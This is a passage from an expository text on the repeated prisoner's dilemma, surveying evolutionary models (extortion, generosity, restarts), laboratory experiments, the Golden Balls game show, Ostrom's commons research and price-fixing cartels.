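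A similar method works against any pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. Such a strategy must specify a response to moves that its users never make against each other. A rare invader can make one of these moves and then reward whichever response the residents don't give. A rival that gives the rewarded response, but otherwise behaves like the residents, will do as well as they do when the invader isn't involved and better than they do against the invader, provided δ is high enough to make the reward worthwhile.

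A population of constant defectors can also be invaded. Suspicious tit-for-tat always defects against constant defectors and against its own kind, so it can enter the population without scoring less than they do. If a few tit-for-tat players then join, it scores 11.4 against each of them, while a constant defector scores 8.

### Why mistakes matter

Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument depends on responses that the residents never have to use. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation occasionally arises, and a rival who responds worse than the residents earns a lower payoff. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Constant defection meets this condition, as does the one-round penalty scheme that survived renegotiation.

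In 1990 Fudenberg and Maskin argued that mistakes can rule out inefficient outcomes if players are extremely patient and their strategies are not too complex. In a population of constant defectors, a few newcomers might cooperate in the first round as a signal. If the other player also cooperates, they keep cooperating. Otherwise they defect from then on. A newcomer who meets a defector loses 1 point in the first round and nothing after that. When two newcomers meet, each earns 2 extra points in every later round. In a long enough game, the lost point hardly matters, so the newcomers spread.

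Other populations could try to deter the signal by punishing it. But mistakes will sooner or later lead two residents to treat each other as badly as they ever do, and a newcomer who gives the signal then cannot be treated any worse for it. When players are less patient, the single point lost by signaling matters, and newcomers who are still rare seldom meet one another to earn it back. This is why constant defection can be stable in one result and not in the other.

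Mistakes also helped a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which did better than tit-for-tat in the evolutionary simulations in Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, whereas two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting after a single mistake.

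With the payoffs used here, however, win-stay, lose-shift barely resists constant defection. It cooperates with a constant defector every other round, so the defector gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, averaging 3. This equals the payoff from steady cooperation, and is slightly better if the players discount the future. To resist defection reliably, the strategy needs either a larger reward for mutual cooperation or a slightly lower chance of cooperating again after mutual defection.

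### Extortion

Among all these strategies, mathematicians and biologists had missed something about the game until 2012. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that Row can tie her average payoff to Column's by a fixed rule, whatever he does. Call what a player gets above P the player's surplus. An extortion strategy makes Row's surplus a multiple χ of Column's:

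(Row's average − P) = χ × (Column's average − P).

Row has to remember only the last round. In Press and Dyson's example of threefold extortion, the second column of the table gives her probabilities of cooperating.

| Last round | Chance that Row cooperates next | Change from her last move | Her surplus minus 3 × his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only Column defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
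| Only Row defected | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In the third column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. For example, if Row has just cooperated and will cooperate next with probability 11/13, the change is −2/13, or −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because Row's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. Each change is the number in the last column divided by 26, so the last column must also average zero, which means that Row's average surplus is three times Column's. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a general proof along these lines.

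If Column always defects, Row soon does too, and both get 1. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Row then averages about 3.73 and Column about 1.91, which are 2.73 and 0.91 more than they get from mutual defection.

Yielding completely is a best reply to extortion, because Column can raise his own surplus only by raising Row's three times as much, and the resulting average payoffs, 3.73 for Row and 1.91 for Column, are already Pareto-efficient. A longer memory would not help him. Press and Dyson proved that against an opponent who remembers only one round, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same results as some strategy that also remembers only one round.

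Row can also use greedier strategies. Sixfold extortion gives her an average of exactly 4 and Column 1.5, the same as in her unequal pattern. As χ grows, the averages approach 4.33 and 1, and Column's reason to cooperate disappears. Row can also fix Column's average on her own, at any level from 1 to 3. For example, if she cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes in the table, he will average 2 whatever he does.

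Extortion and surrender do not form a Nash equilibrium, though, because once Column always cooperates, Row could get 5 a round by always defecting. Extortion works only if Row sticks to her strategy and Column adapts to it. If he thinks she might relent, he can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, and hope for better terms. Press and Dyson remark that this is futile if she has set her strategy and will not revisit it.

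### Why generosity spreads

A successful extortioner attracts imitators and then has to play against them. If two extortioners each demand three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero, so each gets 1, as constant defectors do.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, which do the reverse. A player using one accepts a larger share of any loss relative to R. With the payoffs used here, Row can ensure that her average payoff falls short of 3 by exactly twice as much as Column's. She cooperates for certain if Column cooperated last time, with probability 1/8 if only he defected, and with probability 1/4 if both defected. If this strategy meets a threefold extortioner, the two linear rules together determine both players' average payoffs.

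| | Column: extortion | Column: generosity |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: extortion** | 1, 1 | 2.2, 1.4 |
| **Row: generosity** | 1.4, 2.2 | 3, 3 |

When an extortioner plays a generous player, the extortioner scores 2.2 and the generous player 1.4. But generosity is the better reply to both strategies. Against an extortioner, a generous player scores 1.4 and another extortioner would score 1. Against a generous player, another generous player scores 3 and an extortioner 2.2. In a population of one extortioner and one generous player, the generous player sees the other doing better and copies the extortioner. In a population of five or more where everyone plays everyone else, generous players score more than extortioners in any mix. Constant defectors are harder to displace. A generous player averages about 0.78 against a constant defector, and generosity outscores defection only when more than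 a sixth of the population is generous.

Stewart and Plotkin used somewhat different payoffs and found the same pattern. They started simulated populations of 100 with extortion strategies, which could then mutate and spread by imitation. The populations became generous and stayed that way. When players could use any strategy based only on the previous round, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. These strategies have limited generosity, since in a large population the generous player's loss can be at most about twice the other player's. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from an earlier Stewart and Plotkin tournament to Axelrod's field, the generous strategy described above came first and tit-for-tat fourth.

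Extortion can still last if extortioners never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes that live inside them as two separate populations playing the repeated game. If the microbes evolve faster, they adapt to their hosts by cooperating, while the slower-evolving hosts end up extorting them. In one simulation, the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus.

Such a model can show which strategies will persist given the payoffs, the matching and the way strategies spread, but not that the hosts deserve their 90%. Nor can the other simulations show that generous players ought to bear the larger loss. Payoffs in these models measure how fast a strategy multiplies, which may not match how well its users live. In the mathematical literature, "good strategies" is a technical term for strategies that make mutual cooperation a stable outcome between two players.

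Which strategies persist also depends on the model's assumptions. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found that populations can settle into either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replace old ones, and how much players remember. Stewart and Plotkin later found that selfish strategies can do better when the available payoffs vary, according to Penn Arts & Sciences' *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness*.

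### Starting again with somebody else

Most of these models keep two players together for the whole game. In real life, a cheat can often leave and find a new partner who doesn't know about the cheating, which makes defection hard to punish. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied a version in which each player follows a fixed sequence of moves and the interaction starts again from the first move whenever the two players' moves differ.

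Cooperation from the first round is not stable here, because a defector would get 5 from every new start. Players can protect themselves by defecting at first, which Russell and colleagues call a hazing period. One round of hazing is not enough with these payoffs, because a cheat who defects in the second round gets 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on, averaging 3, as much as an honest player. With two rounds, the cheat repeatedly gets 1, 1, 5 and averages only 2.33. Very patient players can therefore sustain permanent cooperation after two opening defections.

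Longer hazing also works, but it wastes points. Russell and colleagues still found that when players could choose among many sequences, most populations settled on more hazing than they needed. To see why, suppose very patient players defect for either two or three rounds before cooperating. When the two types meet, the player with the shorter hazing cooperates in the third round while the other defects. The interaction then starts again, so they average 0.67 and 2.33 points a round, respectively. Two players with the same sequence eventually get 3 points a round. The shorter hazing survives only if fewer than two in nine players use the longer one.

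This is another stag hunt in which the less efficient outcome is safer. The populations do escape constant defection, and the share of starting points that lead to it shrinks towards zero as players become more patient and use longer sequences. Accidental restarts, in which partners who agree still separate with some probability each round, keep that share above zero. With these payoffs, no cooperative sequence is stable once that probability reaches one half.

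## Laboratory experiments with people

Nobody knows the strategies and payoffs of the people in a laboratory experiment, whereas a simulation's author specifies both. Experimenters can only pay participants money, vary the rules and observe what they do.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

In January 1950, Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play a hundred rounds for pennies. Each player learned nothing about the other except his choices. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the payoffs, which favoured Williams. Alchian's payoff comes first in each cell.

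| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams earned 65. If both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. If both had always defected, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents.

According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Those counts fit the earnings only if both cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, Alchian alone defected in 18 and Williams alone in 8. Williams tried cooperating first. In a story by the economist Barkley Rosser, which Econlib (2013) reprinted, the mathematician also cooperates first and Alchian is slow to reciprocate. Both players cooperated in rounds 83 through 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected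 in round 100.

Alchian kept defecting now and then because he resented that cooperation paid Williams twice as much. He had a point. If he had defected alone in exactly 20 rounds and both had cooperated in the other 80, each would have earned 60 cents, and no other pattern could have given one of them more without giving the other less. He defected alone 18 times, close to that number. But Williams, who wrote "The stinker" in his log after one of these defections, took them as betrayal rather than a claim to a fair share, and he retaliated, which cost them both money. The players could not talk, so they could not agree on which efficient outcome to aim for.

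Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not tend to play Nash equilibria and that a principle of splitting the difference would better predict their behavior. Nash objected that the experiment was one long game, in which a strategy includes reactions to everything the other player has done. Constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium, but he thought nobody could reason backward through a hundred rounds. He expected the players to behave roughly as if the end were unknown, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end", and they did. He was surprised at how much of the available money they failed to win.

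Two players are a tiny sample, though Roth notes that in many later experiments, people also cooperated more than in equilibrium but less than fully. Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments at about the same time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" subjects followed backward induction.

Nash also suggested that a better test of his theory would rotate the players among different opponents and tell them nothing about the others' choices until the end. Experimenters who want to study the one-shot game now use much the same design.

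### Games played once

In 1995 David Sally pooled 37 studies of social dilemmas and found an average cooperation rate of 47.4%. The rates ranged from 5% to 96.9%, so the average is a poor predictor of the rate in any particular game.

Payoffs explain some of the variation in cooperation. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) reviews 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Its index of risk is (P − S)/P, the share of the punishment payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Its index of temptation is (T − R)/T. Risk best explained the differences between one-shot games, and temptation best explained the differences between repeated games of fixed length. Women cooperated more than the average man when risk was low and less when it was high, with no difference overall. In a post for the London School of Economics, Mengel adds that the effect of risk did not weaken as participants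 gained experience.

*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on the finding about risk. Only 36 of the 73 games in Mengel's one-shot data are strict prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff. Among those 36, the effect of risk is small and no longer statistically significant, although a sample that size could easily miss a real effect.

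Gächter and colleagues designed eight games that varied risk, temptation and efficiency separately. They measured efficiency as (R − P)/R, the share of the reward that players lose if both defect. In the first study, 162 students at Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, played all eight games and learned the results only at the end. In the second study, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers played one game each.

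Cooperation rates ranged from 28% to 49% among the students, from 40% to 60% among the workers who played all eight games, and from 47% to 64% among the workers who played only one. In all three groups, people cooperated more when the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection was larger. Greater temptation reduced cooperation only among people who saw several games and could compare them. Risk had no clear effect in any group.

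One of the eight games has payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 20, which are close to the running example's payoffs multiplied by 160. The three groups cooperated in 38%, 40% and 53% of their choices in this game.

Suppose that 40% of people in the running example cooperate and that pairs form at random. Then 16% of pairs reach mutual cooperation, 36% end in mutual defection, and in the remaining 48% one player exploits the other. The average payoff is 2.04, about halfway between the 1 point from mutual defection and the 3 from mutual cooperation. A moderate cooperation rate between strangers therefore does well by the Pareto test, since 64% of pairs reach an efficient outcome, but it also produces a lot of inequality, because three-quarters of those efficient outcomes are exploitation.

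These rates come from people who had not seen how others played. But when people play one stranger after another and see the result of each game, fewer than one in ten may still be cooperating by the end.

### Why cooperation for money does not refute the dominance argument

No experiment can refute the dominance argument, which is about payoffs that include everything a player values. An experiment tests the argument together with the assumptions that participants care only about their own money and that they recognize and make the choice that is best for them. When someone cooperates, at least one of these assumptions is false for that person. Gächter and colleagues are careful to make no claim about how the money in their games relates to what the participants value.

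Participants' beliefs about each other give a clue to which assumption fails. Gächter and colleagues asked each person how likely the other was to cooperate. Among the students, a person certain that the other would cooperate was about 58 percentage points more likely to cooperate than one certain that the other would defect, other things equal. The figures for the two groups of workers were 43 and 57 points.

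In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars, a player who cares only about money gains more from defecting when the other player is more likely to cooperate. If Column cooperates with probability *x*, Row earns 1 + *x* dollars more on average by defecting. But suppose Row would feel as bad about exploiting a cooperator as about losing 3 dollars. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 2 to her, less than the 3 from cooperating, while defecting on a defector is still worth 1 instead of 0. Cooperation gives her 3*x* on average and defection gives her 2*x* + (1 − *x*), so she does better by cooperating if *x* is above one half. If Column feels the same way, they are playing a stag hunt, even though the monetary payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

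Another possible reading of the data is that people's beliefs about what others will do don't cause their choice to cooperate. People who have decided to cooperate may assume that others will do the same, or may reason along the lines of the symmetry argument.

Participants' sense of fairness can outweigh the money, and then they are not playing the game that the experimenter designed. Experimenters noticed this problem early. Roth describes a 1954 paper by Nash and three colleagues that recommended asymmetric games because players in symmetric ones so often agreed on equal shares.

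The defence leaves the theory with no predictions if researchers may infer new payoffs from every surprising choice. They can test the theory better by keeping the payoff table fixed and changing something that matters only to a player who thinks ahead, such as the chance of another round.

### Open-ended games

An experiment cannot last forever, but experimenters can keep players from knowing which round is the last. Roth and J. Keith Murnighan introduced the standard method in 1978. After each round, the computer randomly determines whether there will be another, with probability δ of continuing.

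Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used this method to study how people play after plenty of practice. They recruited 266 undergraduates at New York University and had each play between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new random partner for each game. T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5 or 0.75, with one combination of R and δ per session.

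The table starts with the combination least favourable to cooperation. "Confidence needed" is how confident a player must be that the other will play grim trigger before grim trigger becomes a better choice than constant defection. Cooperation is risk-dominant when this figure is below 50%. The last two columns give the share of players who cooperated in the opening round.

| δ | R | Mutual cooperation stable | Confidence needed | Very first game | All games |
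|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | no | no amount is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 32 | yes | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 40 | yes | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | yes | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 40 | yes | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | yes | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Beginners responded little to the incentives. In their first game, 34% cooperated when cooperation could not be stable, and only 37% did when δ was 0.75 and R was 40. The differences between groups grew with experience. Where cooperation could not be stable, the cooperation rate in opening rounds fell from 29% early in the session to 5.5% after more than a hundred rounds of play. Where it was stable but not risk-dominant, the rate fell from 31% to 22%. The rate rose only where cooperation was risk-dominant, from 47% to 71%.

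So stability seems to be necessary for experienced strangers to cooperate, but far from sufficient. Risk dominance predicts cooperation better because it accounts for what a player stands to lose by trusting the wrong person, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, fewer people cooperated in the last game than in the first. The most favourable combination was the only one in which every session reached a high level of cooperation. The running example at δ = 0.75 needs 20% confidence, which would put it between the last two rows of the table.

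Early luck probably explains some of the variation between sessions. Players were 7 to 34 percentage points more likely, depending on the combination, to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. With only 12 to 20 people in a session, a few early defections could reduce cooperation across the whole group. In four of the six combinations, people were also more willing to cooperate after a long game, perhaps because they had come to expect long games.

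*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016, later published in 2018), pools data from many experiments of this type. It confirms that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this alone does not lead most of them to cooperate.

The results count against the assumption that players will find the efficient outcome if it is stable. In five of the six combinations, mutual cooperation also passes most tests of renegotiation-proofness, which should persuade patient players who can talk to each other. Yet in two of those five, about 80% of opening moves were defections, though the players in these experiments could not talk.

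Dal Bó and Fréchette also estimated which of six strategies their experienced players were using. Constant defection and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80% of the data. The share explained by grim trigger, the strategy theorists usually choose, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People played something very like tit-for-tat even though it is not subgame perfect. The estimates can't rule out strategies outside the list that look the same in short games.

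### Games with a known end

In theory, players who know which round is the last should defect from the start. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared open-ended games with fixed-length games of the same average length. People cooperated more in the open-ended games, so they were responding to the prospect of another round and not just to the number of rounds.

People do cooperate in games of fixed length, and experimenters long disagreed about whether they stop once they have learned the game. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel re-examined the earlier experiments and ran a new one for *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018). They found that players settle on threshold strategies, in which they cooperate up to a certain round as long as the other player does, and defect from then on. With experience, the first defection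 comes earlier, so play moves step by step toward the backward-induction outcome. This can be so slow that cooperation lasts throughout the experiment.

Payoffs had a large effect on the opening move in these games, although in theory they should have had none, because constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome whatever the payoffs are. Much of the effect tracked how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile, as in open-ended games.

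People also cooperate more when they can change their choices more often. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, players could change their choice at any moment during a 60-second game, while their earnings accumulated. In most versions the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%, although everybody knew when the game would end. When the 60 seconds were divided into eight rounds, players cooperated less than half as much, and when each game was a single choice, cooperation fell almost to zero. Cooperation rose steadily as rounds became shorter, and with one-second rounds it was close to the level in continuous time.

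This fits the idea that players ignore small gains. In the running example, a player who defects against grim trigger in the last round earns 2 extra points, however long the game is. That adds about 8% to the earnings from steady cooperation over eight rounds, but only about 1% over sixty.

### Talking beforehand

In the one-shot game, a promise gives a money-maximiser no reason to cooperate or to believe that the other player will, but people respond to promises anyway. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite a 1977 study by Robyn Dawes and colleagues in which discussing the dilemma sharply reduced defection. Later work traced the effect largely to commitments that people made while talking and then kept. It is hard to explain why people would keep a promise to a stranger when it loses them money, unless breaking it is bad for them in some other way. This is more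 evidence that the payoffs in these games include more than money.

Even two selfish players have a reason to communicate in an open-ended game, because if mutual cooperation is stable, each only needs to know that the other intends to cooperate. In 2024 Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler measured the effect of communication in a game with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8. If moves were always visible, grim trigger would be a better choice than always defecting for anyone at least 27% confident that the other player would also use it, so the game already favoured cooperation. But Dvorak and Fehrler made cooperation harder by showing each player only a signal of the other's move, which was wrong 10% of the time even in the clearest condition.

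Anwar and Georgalos report that in this condition a chat before the first round raised cooperation by 53 percentage points, and a chat before every round raised it further. The most effective messages were plain proposals that both players cooperate. With a chat before every round, all the players in this condition used strategies that overlook an occasional defection and return to cooperation after it breaks down.

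That tolerance is sensible when signals can be wrong. A game with δ = 0.8 lasts five rounds on average, and in five rounds of steady cooperation the two players receive ten signals. There is about a 65% chance that at least one signal falsely shows a defection, so two grim-trigger players would punish each other without cause in most such games. Players who are able to talk to each other can explain what happened.

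It is less certain that talking during the game does more than talking before it. A 2010 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet found no significant difference between the two. Continued talk may help mostly when players have misunderstandings to clear up, as they did in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment.

Anwar and Georgalos used the same payoffs and continuation probability but showed every move correctly. Most participants played against an AI system, but in a comparison group, pairs of people chatted before every round and cooperated about 77% of the time. Tit-for-tat best described 40% of the people in this group, the largest share for any strategy. Only 15% seemed to cooperate unconditionally, though the two strategies are hard to tell apart when hardly anybody defects. If these estimates are right, many people who had agreed to cooperate were still ready to retaliate.

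People who can talk therefore tend to find the agreement that is better for both, roughly as the theory of renegotiation assumes. These games were symmetric, however, so the efficient agreement was also the equal one. Alchian and Williams played an asymmetric game, so they would have had more to disagree about if they had been allowed to talk.

### People against extortion

An extortion strategy makes the other player choose between efficiency and fairness. A player who gives in to threefold extortion earns 1.91 points a round while the extortioner earns 3.73, but giving in is still his best reply if he cares only about his own points.

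In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had each participant play a long game against a computer program that followed either an extortion strategy or a generous one. Participants did not know what kind of opponent they faced. The extortioners earned more than every person they played, but less than the generous programs did, because people refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners.

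A player can punish a threefold extortioner by refusing to cooperate, since she loses three points for each point he gives up. If he never cooperates, he loses 0.91 points a round and she loses 2.73. She earns more than the 3 points of steady mutual cooperation only if he accepts at least 73% of the gain available to him. An extortioner may therefore do better by asking for less when the other player cares about fairness.

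This does not contradict Press and Dyson's theorem, because the programs did tie the two players' earnings together as designed. The assumption that the other player would adapt to maximise his own money was wrong.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski attributed the refusals to a concern for fairness. But a participant who didn't know that the opponent's strategy was fixed might also have been holding out for better terms. In 2016 Zhijian Wang and colleagues ran a much longer version and told the participants that they were playing a computer. In this version, extortion earned more than generosity, and once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as much with the extortioner as with the generous program.

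## Observations of game shows, shared resources and cartels

People in most laboratory games play for a few dollars and know that a researcher is studying them. Contestants on the British television show Golden Balls, which was not designed for research, played a version of the prisoner's dilemma for as much as £100,150.

### Golden Balls

At the end of each episode, two finalists who had met only on the show secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each took half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. For a jackpot of 6 points, the payoffs in money are these:

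| | Column splits | Column steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Row splits** | 3, 3 | 0, 6 |
| **Row steals** | 6, 0 | 0, 0 |

Stealing earns more than splitting if the other player splits, but the same if the other player steals. In the running example, defecting earns more in both cases. If Column splits with probability *x*, Row earns 3*x* more on average by stealing, compared with 1 + *x* in the running example.

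This changes which outcomes are stable. If the players care only about money, an outcome where one steals from the other is now stable, because the loser gets nothing whether they split or steal. The outcome is also Pareto-efficient and pays out as much in total as an even split. To condemn it, we have to care about how the money is divided, what it is worth to each person, or whether the winner broke a promise.

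Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 287 of the 288 episodes broadcast between 2007 and 2009. The average jackpot was £13,416. The median was £4,300, which is more than ten weeks of median British earnings. Of the 574 finalists, 52.8% split. Both players split in 31% of episodes, one stole from the other in 44%, and both stole in 25%, leaving both with nothing. Pairing the same choices at random would have produced two splitters 28% of the time and two stealers 22%, so finalists matched each other's choices only slightly more often than chance would predict.

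When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73% of finalists split. The rate fell to about 45% for larger jackpots but stayed roughly level from about £1,500 upwards, although economists have often argued that people become more selfish as the stakes rise. A few hundred pounds would be a large stake in a laboratory experiment, but van den Assem and colleagues suggest that it looked like "peanuts" to finalists who had hoped for tens of thousands. In the early episodes, before contestants could learn from television what a normal jackpot was, finalists also split more often when the largest jackpot they could have had was bigger.

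The finalists could talk before choosing, and 53% explicitly promised to split. Those who promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to split, which made a promise the best available predictor of a player's choice. Promising may not have caused them to split, since people who already meant to split may have been more willing to promise. Players whose opponent had promised were no more likely to split, and perhaps slightly less likely.

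In the laboratory, people who expected cooperation were much more likely to cooperate. Van den Assem and colleagues think the contestants probably couldn't tell whom to trust. When other researchers showed people clips from a similar Dutch show, viewers rated the players who went on to cooperate as only seven percentage points more likely to do so than those who didn't. Another possible explanation, based on the payoffs, is that a believable promise raises *x*, and with it the money a player can expect to make by stealing, which could cancel out a wish to return the other player's kindness.

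Contestants whose opponent had earlier tried to vote them off were about 21 percentage points less likely to split, though there were only 28 such people. An opponent's earlier lies about the cash values hidden in the balls had no detectable effect, perhaps because everybody expected bluffing.

We know exactly how much money each choice could bring, but not what else the players wanted. A contestant who expects the other to steal can split at no cost and look generous in front of millions of viewers. Another might steal to avoid looking like a fool. The producers also chose the contestants, who then voted some players out before the final. The show is therefore good evidence that many people will forgo large sums in public, but weaker evidence about what they would do in private.

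### Fisheries, pastures and irrigation

The finalists had no reason to expect that they would deal with each other again, but people who share a fishery or a pasture may deal with each other for decades. Each of them would gain by taking more, but if they all do, they ruin the resource. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that had avoided this without privatising the resource or handing it to the state.

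In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade any villager to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it could keep half of each fine, so he gained by catching offenders. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishermen drew lots for the fishing sites each September, then moved along by one site every day, so everyone got a turn at the best sites. Monitoring took almost no effort, because a crew that took the wrong site would meet the crew whose turn it was.

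These rules differ, but in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom found that long-lasting systems tended to have certain arrangements in common:

- Everybody knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
- The amount each person may take suits local conditions and reflects the labour or money that they put in.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and are users themselves or answer to them.
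- Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts their right to organise.
- In large systems, small local groups run most things within a wider organisation.

Several of these solve problems from the theory of repeated games. Without monitoring, people cannot see who defected, so they cannot make their own cooperation depend on what others did. Mild penalties keep a single lapse or mistaken accusation from setting off permanent retaliation, as in a grim-trigger strategy. The government's acceptance matters because a village cannot easily enforce its own rules if outsiders can appeal to officials who refuse to recognise those rules. So even these communities sometimes had some outside support.

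Survival shows that an arrangement is fairly stable, but not that it is efficient, because under the folk theorem wasteful rules can last too. Evidence of efficiency requires a comparison. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that farmers in Nepal who ran their own irrigation systems tended to grow more rice, share water more equally and keep the channels in better repair than farmers on government-run systems. She took this, together with studies of forests around the world, as evidence against the assumption that governments always manage resources better than users do, though it does not show that users always manage them better.

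Some communities failed to manage a shared fishery. Fishermen at Mawelle in Sri Lanka also took turns, in their case at hauling large nets from the beach. But families could get more turns by adding nets, and they kept adding them long after the extra nets had stopped being worth their cost. At Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, too many boats joined the fishery. People in both places had good reason to cooperate but no effective way to limit the number of boats or nets.

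Ostrom included groups that failed to sustain a shared resource, but nobody knows how many more there were. A village that ruined its pasture in a decade may have left no records or members to interview, unlike one that has managed its pasture for five centuries. We can learn from her cases what successful groups tend to do, but not how likely a new group is to succeed. We also can't tell from them whether the rules were fair to people excluded from using the resource.

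### Cartels

Companies that fix prices need many of the same arrangements as Ostrom's villagers, including quotas, monitoring and a way to settle disputes. In a cartel, "cooperating" means keeping to the agreed high price. Buyers, like the robbers' victims, are outside the game, and they pay more when the members cooperate.

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, describe cartels as trying to escape a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that *n* firms share a monopoly profit of M equally in every period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of M once, and competition then drives profits to zero. Keeping to the agreement is worth M/(*n*(1 − δ)), so a firm has no reason to cheat if

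δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, the same as for grim trigger in the running example, and 0.9 for ten. Even so, real cartels operate in industries with many firms, usually with the help of a trade association.

In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, the average life of a cartel was between 3.7 and 10 years, and most often around five. But many cartels collapse within a year, as a group of aluminium phosphide producers did in 1990 when one major firm refused to raise its prices. Others last five or ten years, and a few last for generations, such as the De Beers diamond cartel, which lasted about a century before it first broke down. Burnier da Silveira (2025), in *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil*, found a similar spread among 120 cartels that the Brazilian authorities had punished. They lasted four years on average, but about a fifth lasted less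 than three months and the longest lasted around twenty years.

Cheating ended fewer than one in ten cartel episodes in the detailed histories of 19 industries that Levenstein and Suslow examined, although theory suggests it should be the main danger. Competition from new firms ended just over a third of the episodes, and failed bargaining about a quarter. Levenstein and Suslow also used these histories because the figures from the samples of international cartels do not separate secret price cuts from open quarrels. In those samples, cheating and disagreement together ended between 24% and 59% of cartels.

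Cartel members could still be strongly tempted to cheat, and successful cartels put a lot of effort into making cheating visible, for example by selling through a joint agency or reporting their sales to each other. When a member did break the rules, the others often avoided a price war. Members of an international bromine cartel usually negotiated a payment from the offender, which is close to the renegotiation-proof penalty that hurts only the player who defected. But they still relied on the threat of harsher punishment. When war stopped the German producers from exporting, and so from punishing anyone abroad, the American firm Dow began selling in the regions that the agreement had reserved for the Germans.

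*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of international cartels, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. This fits poorly with a simple reading of the folk theorem, in which threats hold a cartel together. However, a threat that works never has to be carried out, and retaliation may also be a symptom of a cartel that was already failing.

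The discount factor is harder to observe, but interest rates are a rough guide to it, since future profits are worth less today when rates are high. The 2011 study found that changes in members' own discount rates affected cartels, but market interest rates did not. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) examined more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013, and found that they broke up more often when real interest rates were high. Both results fit the idea that impatience undermines cooperation, but they conflict on whether interest rates measure impatience well.

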